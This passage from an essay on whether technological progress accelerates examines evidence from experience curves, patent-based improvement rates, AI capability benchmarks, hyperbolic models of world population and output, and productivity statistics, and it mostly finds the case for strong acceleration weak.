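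The method worked well enough that its forecast errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. This let Farmer and Lafond estimate, for example, that solar modules had only about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013. Some technologies changed course abruptly, but too rarely to make forecasting useless. These results support the idea that technological trends persist. But the model uses a constant average rate of improvement, so it supports a forecast of continued progress at the same percentage rate and gives no reason to expect a faster one.

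Accumulated production, rather than time, may drive costs down. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose the fall is 20% per doubling, and production doubles every three years. Costs then fall by about 7% a year, and a generalised Moore's law would fit them equally well. Nagy and colleagues compared six such formulas on 62 technologies in "Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. In "How well do experience curves predict technological progress?" (2017), forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

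The effects of accumulated production and the passage of time are hard to tell apart because production has usually grown exponentially over time. The distinction matters for forecasting, however. If Wright's law holds and costs depend on accumulated production, a cost curve flattens when sales of the product stop growing, regardless of the year. War production helps separate the two effects because output jumped so suddenly. A study of American military goods in the Second World War found that each accounted for about half of the fall in costs.

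These samples are biased towards changing technologies, because researchers can only use technologies for which someone kept a long record, and people keep records of things that are changing. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to avoid this bias by using patents. They sorted about five million US patents, granted from 1976 to 2015, into 1,757 technologies. For each technology, they calculated how central its patents are in the citation network, because centrality had correlated closely with the speed of improvement in 30 technologies with measured records. They then used that relationship to estimate improvement rates for all the others.

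| Technology | Estimated yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Client-server network management | 228.8% | 4 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Medical diagnostics | 23.1% | 3 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years |
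| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Mechanical hair removal | 1.9% | 36 years |

(The rates are exponents in a formula for continuous growth, so 42.6% compounds to about 53% over a year.)

The average rate was 19% a year, but a few very fast technologies pull it up. More than 60% of the technologies improve at less than 12.5% a year, and nearly 83% at less than 25%. Only 201 of the 1,757 improve faster than integrated circuits, which Singh and colleagues put at 36.5%, and about half of those 201 are in computing or telecommunications. All of the twenty fastest involve software. The final version of the study, published in 2021, has slightly different figures, but the rates are similarly skewed. Its top rate is 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

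The highest estimated rates of improvement are for software. They are also the most doubtful, because few people have measured software performance over long periods and there is less data to check the estimates against than for other technologies. The method also assigns each technology one constant rate for the whole period, so it can show that technologies improve at very different rates, but not whether any of them is speeding up.

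### Can computing stand for technology?

These results weaken the case for generalizing from computing to technology as a whole. Chips are among the fastest-improving technologies, and a typical technology improves several times more slowly. Progress is uneven even within computing. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Thompson and Sherry (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than a thousand research papers and found that about half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while about 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for.

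Some important technologies have stalled. Aircraft went from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to jet airliners cruising at about 900 kilometres an hour in the late 1950s. Airliners today fly at about the same speed. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but its operators retired it in 2003 and no other supersonic airliner has replaced it. Aircraft have become safer, quieter and more economical, so a chart of fuel burned per passenger would show much more progress than a chart of speed.

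By one measure, drug discovery has become less productive. Scannell and colleagues found in "Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency" (2012) that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This is compatible with the 7% annual improvement that Singh and colleagues estimate for pharmaceuticals, because medicines can improve while each new one costs more to find, but it shows that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the unit.

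Technology as a whole could speed up even if no part of it does, because the fast technologies could come to dominate, but it could also slow down. To see how it could speed up, suppose two technologies both start at a performance of 100, and one improves by 2% a year and the other by 40%. If we simply add their performance together, the total grows by 21% in the first year and by over 38% in the eleventh, because by then nearly all of it comes from the fast one. The total accelerates in the strong sense even though each technology improves at a constant rate.

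A buyer who starts by spending half her budget on each technology, and keeps buying the same quantities while prices fall in line with performance, sees her costs drop by 15% in the first year but only 3% in the eleventh. By then the fast technology is so cheap that further savings on it hardly matter, and almost all her money goes to the slow one. The same history is an acceleration by the first index, which is the kind people use when they add up raw computing power, and a slowdown when measured by her costs. For most questions about how much technology changes people's lives, the cost index seems to me at least as relevant.

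Computing could still matter more than its share of patents suggests, because other fields use it. But a forecaster who argues this has to show that cheaper computation speeds those fields up. In drug discovery, the cost per new drug rose for decades even though researchers' computers kept improving.

### AI's own curves

The curves most relevant to superintelligence are those of AI itself, and they have been very steep since 2024. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve falls to one half. It was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in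 August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR's 2025 paper, "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", gave a doubling time of 207 days. "Time Horizon 1.1", which METR published in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, gave about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. On their face, these figures show acceleration in the strong sense. Doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

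Later estimates are less extreme. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In June, Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" put the doubling time at roughly four months, or about an eightfold increase a year, which is still much faster than the older trend.

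METR's test can't show whether the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated in March, as "at least 16 hours", and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks of about that length, and its set has few that take people that long. Once a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, the fitted curve has to extend past the data, and a few results can change the estimate greatly. METR also warned that its June figures, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust. No newer METR horizon seems to have appeared by early October.

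A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to one half, so the horizon would be infinite if the success rate levelled off above one half. This could happen to a system that is reliable but quite limited. A horizon that rises sharply, or even a formula for it with a finite-time singularity, would therefore not by itself mean that intelligence was growing in the same way.

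Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", which uses data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has since held steady. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026 is about 16 points a year.

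Progress on Epoch's index became faster and has not become noticeably faster since, which looks like the jump to a steeper line that Nordhaus found for the 1940s. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An invention of that kind can speed up progress once without causing further acceleration. Index points also have no natural zero, so a percentage growth rate makes little sense for them.

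This evidence cannot confirm a law of history, mostly because the record is so short. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error from misjudging the slope exceeds the error from future shocks once a forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back. For data from 2024 onwards, that point is about three years ahead. The estimated rate also depends on the starting date, as METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days come from the same measurements with different first years. Anyone looking for a break in a short, noisy series is likely to choose the starting date that gives the steepest trend.

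A law of accelerating technology would also have to hold for technologies chosen without regard to how fast they were improving. AI gets so much attention now partly because it is improving quickly. The same was true of passenger aircraft around 1960, after more than half a century of rising speeds.

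## World population and economic output over the long run

Four decades before Modis and Panov compiled their lists of milestones, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted the same kind of curve to world population. People are easier to count than milestones, and for most of history their number depended on technology, because better tools and crops fed more of them.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that a larger human population might live better and grow faster, because people communicate and can join forces against nature. Biologists often assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food, which gives an S-curve that fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster's group let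 the growth rate rise with an unknown power of population, and estimated the power from 24 published figures for world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The estimate was very close to one, which means that when population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, as in the hyperbolic example with φ = 2.

Their formula, with *t* as the calendar year, was

*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

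The formula typically missed the 24 population figures by about 7%. The .87 in 2026.87 puts the date of infinite population in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the choice of 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. Bellina and colleagues give the constants for a rounded version, *N* = 215,000/(2026 − *t*) million. The table compares both versions with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

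| Year | Rounded formula | Original formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 35.8 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | infinite | 205 | 8.3 |

The rounded formula gives an infinite population on 1 January 2026. The original date is about five weeks away as of early October 2026, but it no longer matters. The UN's 2024 projections put the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion, the figure the rounded formula gives for 2000, and show a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

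World population stayed above the original formula's predictions for more than thirty years. Umpleby made this point in *Science* in 1987, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it still held in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But growth had stopped following the formula's pattern about twenty years earlier. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the economist David Roodman (2020) notes that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gives only 1.7% for 1968, so population had built up a lead over the prediction. For 1987 the formula gives 2.5%, while the actual rate was about 1.8%, but because of that lead, total population stayed above the prediction for several more years.

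The formula was bound to fail soon anyway, because it requires population growth of more than 4% a year from 2002 onwards, and hardly any country has ever sustained that through births alone.

Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their date by calculating how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population figures up to their own time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have done so to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that by 1960 the uncertainty was down to about ten years. The time remaining was shrinking too. The error is about a quarter of the time remaining for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and for 1960. A date that is uncertain by a fixed share of the time remaining will always seem to become more precise as it gets closer, whether or not anything happens on it. The data do not determine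 the date very precisely either. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, moving doomsday to about 2100 and the exponent to 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's idea about coalitions was too vague to explain why the growth rate should be proportional to population. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that people multiply until food runs short, so population depends on how much food technology can get out of the land. Later growth theorists pointed out that ideas are nonrival, meaning one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. If each person has some small chance of inventing something useful and everyone can copy it, twice as many people produce twice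 as many inventions, and all of them benefit from each one.

In the simplest version, output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *p*, while the amount of land is fixed:

*Y* = *Ap*<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α is below 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person, *Ap*<sup>α−1</sup>, therefore falls as population grows. In a Malthusian world, population rises or falls until output per person is back at subsistence level, so the level of technology determines how many people can be supported. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

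The other half of the model is that technology improves faster when there are more people to improve it:

*A*′/*A* = *gp*

Putting the two halves together gives the growth rate of population:

*p*′/*p* = *gp*/(1 − α)

Everything on the right except *p* is constant, so the growth rate is proportional to population. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, a population of 200 million grows by 0.1% and one of a billion by 0.5%.

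Faster-than-exponential growth requires a feedback loop in which larger populations produce more ideas and better technology supports larger populations. If inventions came at a steady percentage rate regardless of population, technology and population would both grow exponentially. If population did not respond to technology, the number of inventors would stay the same and technology would again grow exponentially.

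Kremer tested the model against estimates of world population going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose with population, as growth theory and von Foerster's curve had already led him to expect. His test on separate regions is more interesting because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve through time.

When the last ice age ended, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off several regions of the world from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus and later sailors reconnected them, and they did. In about 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farms and calendars. Australia, whose people hunted and gathered, came third. Kremer, quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*,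 puts Tasmania behind the Australian mainland because Tasmanians had no boomerangs, bone needles or means of making fire. Collins explains in *More people, more ideas* that Kremer's fifth and smallest region was Flinders Island, off Tasmania, and that population density followed the same order as land area. Flinders also fits the pattern, because its isolated inhabitants died out.

If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120. However, the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the test can't separate the effect of population from the effect of those resources. In Tasmania, archaeologists have found bone tools from thousands of years ago, which suggests that Tasmanians once made them and later stopped. A population of a few thousand may be too small to keep all its skills. That would support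 a link between population and technology, but it is not the mechanism in Kremer's equation. Even a perfect ranking in 1500 shows only that larger populations got further, not that their growth rates rose in proportion to their size or kept rising.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The model requires better technology to lead people to have more children, as it did for most of history. But technology can improve faster than the population can grow. When it does, output per person rises above subsistence, and families have to decide how to use the surplus.

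By UN estimates, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One common explanation, which the economist Oded Galor has developed, is that modern technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Kremer allowed for such a decline in a fuller version of his model, where population growth rises with income when incomes are low and falls as income rises further.

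More people may still produce more ideas, but those ideas no longer make the population grow. So even if a hyperbolic curve fits population figures from before 1960 well, that doesn't justify extending it past the date when this feedback loop broke. Anyone who expects hyperbolic growth to resume has to identify another way for output to produce more inventors, such as a larger share of people doing research, or AI systems that do the work of researchers.

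Growth in world output slowed less than population growth because output per person kept rising. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes economic growth today as exponential. This fits the last half century well, but it is a serious problem for a theory of continuing acceleration. Most of the later argument is therefore about gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices.

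### Foraging, farming, industry

In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes", the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with a few separate exponentials instead of a smooth hyperbola. Each phase has a constant growth rate, and the rate rises only when a faster phase overtakes a slower one.

The doubling times are roughly:

| Phase | Doubling time | Times faster than the phase before |
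|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 |

In the simplest form of the model, world output is the sum of the exponentials. As in the example of a fast and a slow technology, growth in the total speeds up while the fast component takes over, then settles at the faster rate. On this account, the industrial component would always have been growing quickly but was too small to notice until recently. It is hard to say what that component could have consisted of two million years ago, so the sum is best treated as a description of the curve's shape.

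Hanson then considered a fourth phase, in which world output would double every three months if growth were 60 times faster than in the industrial phase, or every three weeks if it were 250 times faster. His fitted values gave doubling times of days or weeks. As Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* put it, another step of this size would double the world economy "between now and Christmas". In Hanson's fits, each phase multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings. Eight doublings at the industrial rate take 120 years, so he thought a new phase might well arrive within the next century.

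This extrapolation uses only two transitions. Their sizes differ by a factor of four, and two cases are too few to show how much a third might vary, or whether there will be one. The model also doesn't explain why the transitions happened. If farming and industry each depended on conditions that came together only once, the two transitions are no basis for predicting another.

### Roodman's random histories

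People had mostly judged both the hyperbolic and phase models by how well a line matched the points on a chart. This is a weak test, because an analyst can dismiss any number of misses as noise. Testing a model properly requires stating what kind of noise it allows.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tried to do this for world output. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how seriously to take the idea of explosive growth. His model is roughly

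growth rate = *sy*<sup>*B*</sup> + δ + a random shock

where *y* is gross world product, *s* and *B* are constants to estimate, and δ, which turns out to be slightly negative, covers losses such as forgotten skills and worn-out tools. In the notation of the first section, *B* is φ − 1, so growth accelerates in the strong sense only if *B* is above zero.

Shocks in this model have lasting effects because growth depends on the size of the economy. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and a lucky invention does the opposite. Roodman plotted twenty simulated histories, starting in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars). Output reached infinity before 3000 BCE in one of them, while in others it had still not done so by 5000 CE.

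His preferred estimate of *B* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. He had hoped that randomness would make the singularity only one possibility among several, but starting from the level of output in 2019, the chance that a simulated history never reaches infinity was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way.

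The projected date of the explosion depends on the data. When Roodman added three very rough estimates from before 10,000 BCE, it moved to 2041. When he also used yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, it was 2060. For population alone, the date was later, 2175, because the series includes the fall in birth rates. Output per person stayed almost flat for so long and then rose so suddenly that the best-fitting model usually produced an explosion before 6600 BCE.

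The million-year version of the model has a different problem, which is that it gives early humans a 97.8% chance of never reaching an economic takeoff. Humanity may have been lucky, and if it had not been, nobody would be around to fit the model. Roodman also considers the simpler explanation that the model leaves out too much.

He then ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data from before each date and checking where the actual figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly between the lowest and highest percentiles. Instead, high and low results clustered in time. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the data up to 1700 implied, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier surprises. The four figures since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution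 was thus too sudden for a smooth hyperbola with random shocks, and recent growth has been too slow and too steady.

Output has recently grown more slowly than the curve predicts. On a smooth curve of this type, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the years remaining until the singularity. With *B* at 0.55 and the singularity in 2047, output should have grown by 6.5% in 2019 and should be growing by nearly 9% in 2026. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year, and has since grown by roughly 3% in most years. By the same formula, 3% growth puts the singularity about 60 years away, and it will still be about 60 years away in 2050 if growth stays at that rate.

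Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output, and his reason comes from economic theory. The standard growth models of the 1950s let capital grow through investment but produced steady growth because they assumed that technology improved at a fixed rate set outside the model. If investment can improve technology too, growth is usually explosive. Suppose an economy has one unit of technology and one of every other input, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, technology and all the other inputs double, so output rises to four units. If the extra investment then adds four units to each stock, every stock rises from two to six, and output rises from 4 to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

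The instability can also lead to collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew faster and faster until it exhausted them, then collapsed. Neither simulation lets people change their behaviour as things start to go wrong, which he considers one of the model's main flaws.

### How good are the old numbers?

All of these models depend on estimates for periods when nobody was counting. The standard source for ancient population is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky."

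Scholars can estimate ancient populations from censuses, such as those held in Rome and China, and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. There is much less evidence for earlier periods. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman both used figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson dismissed these as forty-year-old speculations and chose newer estimates, but those may be no better. Roodman checked one of the newer estimates, half a million people, and found that its stated assumptions about land and density gave almost ten million.

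Estimates of ancient output are weaker still. Before the year 1, Roodman's series is essentially population multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. Between later dates with income estimates, he assumed income rose and fell with population, so his figure for average income drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. For most of the last 12,000 years, therefore, the output series doesn't provide evidence independent of the population series.

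In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for the whole period from 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at newer archaeological data, including studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in a place as a sign of its population. The datasets with the best empirical basis were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth.

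He concluded that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off jump fits the evidence at least as well. He guessed that earlier growth was messy, with a rough upper limit in each era. He also thought that Kremer's model exaggerated how much of premodern growth came from innovation.

Whether population growth appears to have accelerated between 10,000 BCE and 1500 depends heavily on a few guesses. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. With these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 in the second, so growth accelerated. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low by a third and the true number was 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years,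 which means growth slowed. An error of this size is possible, since one widely used database gives a range of plus or minus 75% for that date.

Roodman tested for errors in the old data by raising or lowering all his figures, changing the oldest ones the most, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts every ancient figure in the same direction. It doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection that individual figures may be wrong in different directions, and that the shape of the curve between 10,000 BCE and 1500 depends on a few of them.

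### When growth began in England

England has much better records, with accounts and wage books going back to the thirteenth century. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870 in "When Did Growth Begin?", first circulated in 2021.

Wages alone are a misleading measure of productivity. The Black Death and later plagues killed about half the English population, which left more land for each survivor, so wages rose without any improvement in technology. When the population recovered, wages fell again. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how wages respond to the number of workers when technology stays the same, then looked for wage changes that population could not explain. They found almost none until about 1600, since wages and population moved in opposite directions along the same curve. After that, England could support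 more workers at a given wage, so productivity must have risen. It grew modestly for two centuries and faster from about 1810.

Von Foerster's formula implies that world population rose by about 80% between 1250 and 1600. In Kremer's model, with α at two thirds, that requires technology to improve by about 22%, but in England technology did not improve over this period. This is evidence that growth started late rather than following a hyperbola that had been rising gently for thousands of years.

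England is only one country, and it had less than 1% of the world's people in 1600. Growth for the world as a whole could follow a hyperbola even if some places stagnated while others moved ahead, and technology in China or Italy may have improved while England's did not. But the industrial revolution began in England, so if the run-up to it was smooth anywhere, we might expect it to have been smooth there. The English record also has two steps, around 1600 and 1810, which suggests that a single jump is too simple a description.

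### The case for a smooth curve

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong enough to make the growth rates before and after it meaningless. But he thought this should make people more uncertain without making them favour the view that growth rose in sudden jumps. He argued that removing the doubtful figures takes away one piece of evidence for steady acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, because growth between the year 1 and 1500 was slower than a hyperbola would suggest.

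Christiano also argued that the comparison favored the three exponentials, because a model with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better. Three exponentials need three growth rates and two dates for the switches, while a hyperbola needs only a few constants. Even so, three exponentials fit the data after 1500, the best we have, badly. Those data show the growth rate rising over several centuries, while the model has a single switch to a constant rate. Christiano suspected that people believe in sudden revolutions mainly because of the stories they learned about farming and industry, and those stories are no more reliable than the population figures.

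His point about the centuries after 1500 is his strongest, and the English record partly supports it, since growth there picked up twice. It is weaker as an argument about the future, because a single transition spread over three hundred years also produces growth rates that rise while it lasts and then stop rising. Growth in output per person in the richest countries seems to have followed this pattern. According to Roodman's figures, US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no clear upward trend.

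Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used accelerating growth to help argue that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for accelerating growth and said he was far from confident. That assessment seems about right for the period before 1500.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which means a *B* of exactly 1. Any *B* above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting 1 doesn't settle the question in the title. This is mathematically correct, but a smaller *B* puts the singularity much further away. If output is growing at 3% a year, the singularity is about 33 years away with *B* at 1, about 330 years away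 with *B* at 0.1 and more than 3,000 years away with *B* at 0.01. Nobody could distinguish a *B* of 0.01 from exponential growth using historical data, and it would be no reason to expect anything unusual this century.

He also pointed out that Hanson's phases, though they are separate jumps in growth rather than a smooth curve, still lead to a singularity if the jumps continue. If the economy doubles every few weeks in a fourth phase, a fifth could follow within months or years in which it doubles every few hours, and so on. If each phase lasts a similar number of doublings and is many times faster than the one before, infinitely many phases fit into a finite time.

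Roodman was open to that picture, and his tests had shown that the industrial revolution was more than random noise around a smooth trend. But he also gave significant weight to the possibility that the jumps are "entirely behind us". Fitting a hyperbola or listing past phases can't rule that out, because history contains only two or three such jumps and there is no agreed explanation of what caused them.

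## Evidence that innovation has slowed

World output is a poor measure of technology because it also grows when there are more people, more machines or longer working hours. For roughly the last century, economists have had good enough data to subtract the effects of these factors.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Suppose a bakery with two bakers and one oven makes 100 loaves a day. If it doubles both and makes 200 loaves, its TFP has not changed. If it makes 220, its TFP has risen by 10%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) applies this calculation to American business outside farming. In 2025, output grew by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%. The difference, allowing for rounding, is TFP growth of 0.8%.

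TFP is only a proxy for technology, since it covers everything that the inputs can't explain, including economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. It also fluctuates from year to year. FRED's data page *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* shows TFP growth of 3.9% in 2021 and −1.1% in 2022. American technology surely did not get worse in 2022, so only averages over many years are informative.

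### The fast half-century

The economist Robert Gordon has made the best-known case that progress has slowed. In an article for the IMF (2016), he calculates that US output per hour grew by 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970, more than a percentage point faster than in the three decades before or the four decades after. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for most of the difference. In his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he puts TFP growth at 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.64% from 1970 to 2014.

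Gordon attributes the slowdown to the narrower scope of inventions after 1970. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water changed almost every part of daily life, while computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information. Gordon adds that many of the older improvements could happen only once, such as Americans moving from farms to cities, no longer having to carry water and heating their homes to a constant temperature.

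This is true, but any invention can happen only once. The argument applies to the future only if there will be no new inventions of comparable size, and past growth rates can't show that. Gordon also expects six "headwinds", such as an ageing population and debt, to slow growth, but most have little to do with technology. His later paper *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* attributes only half of the fall in US economic growth after 2006 to slower productivity growth.

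Newer official figures are a little better than those of the 2010s:

| Period | US TFP growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | Gordon |
| 1970–2014 | 0.64% | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

(The two sources cover slightly different parts of the economy, so small differences between them mean little.)

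The only figures for 2026 are for output per hour, which also rises when workers get more equipment. The 3.6% in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) is a single quarter's annualised rate. Over the full year to that quarter, output per hour rose 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. According to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, the Bureau revised growth upward, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025.

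Productivity growth has recovered to about its pace in the 1990s, when output per hour also rose by 2.2% a year. It is still below the 2.7% of 2000–2007 and the rate during Gordon's fast half-century. If technology had been accelerating in the strong sense, the most recent rates should be the highest.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

A lower percentage can still mean a larger gain if the total has grown enough, so these figures don't rule out acceleration in the weak sense. Philippon (2023) tested whether the yearly gains have grown in *Additive Growth*, and found that US TFP has risen by about the same amount every year since the Second World War. If we set its 1947 level to 1, the yearly gain is about 0.025, which was 2.5% of the total in 1947. After forty years TFP had doubled, so the same gain was 1.25%, and after sixty years it was 1%.

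Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983 and extended both to 2019. Actual TFP stayed close to the line and fell far short of the exponential. On this reading there is no slowdown to explain, because constant gains become smaller percentages of a growing total.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran a more demanding test, comparing an exponential model of TFP with a straight-line one. They began in 1890 with 90% confidence in the exponential model, used each model to forecast TFP ten years ahead from the data available at the time of the forecast, and shifted their confidence towards the model that forecast better. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by the end of the century nearly all their confidence was in the straight-line model. That model also did better in most of the 23 countries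 they studied, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. TFP followed roughly straight lines even in Taiwan and South Korea during their "miracle" years. The results for China were inconclusive because its growth took off around 1980.

TFP that grows in a straight line doesn't accelerate in either sense. Living standards can still accelerate in the weak sense, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If capital keeps pace with output and earns a third of all income, output per worker rises with TFP to the power of 1.5. As TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per worker goes from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2. The second gain is larger than the first (2.4 against 1.8) but smaller in percentage terms (84% against 183%). An earlier version of the paper, Philippon (2022), also forecasts that in the distant future, gains in living standards will keep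 getting larger while growth rates approach zero.

Extended backward, Philippon's postwar line reaches zero in 1907, so his model needs occasional breaks at which the yearly gain increases. He finds one around 1930 in the American data and two more, around 1650 and 1830, in British output per person. At the American break, the yearly gain more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, so growth accelerated in both absolute and percentage terms for a while before the percentage rate began to fall again.

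The gap between breaks did shrink, from 180 years to 100. If it had shrunk again in the same proportion, the next break would have come in the mid-1980s, during the computer revolution, but the American data show no break then.

A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, cites a critique arguing that exponential models fit longer periods better, and that the linear model fits recent data better mainly because of the models' assumptions about random errors. Yearly fluctuations in TFP have stayed about the same size in absolute terms, so a model in which they grow along with TFP may score badly even if it has the right trend.

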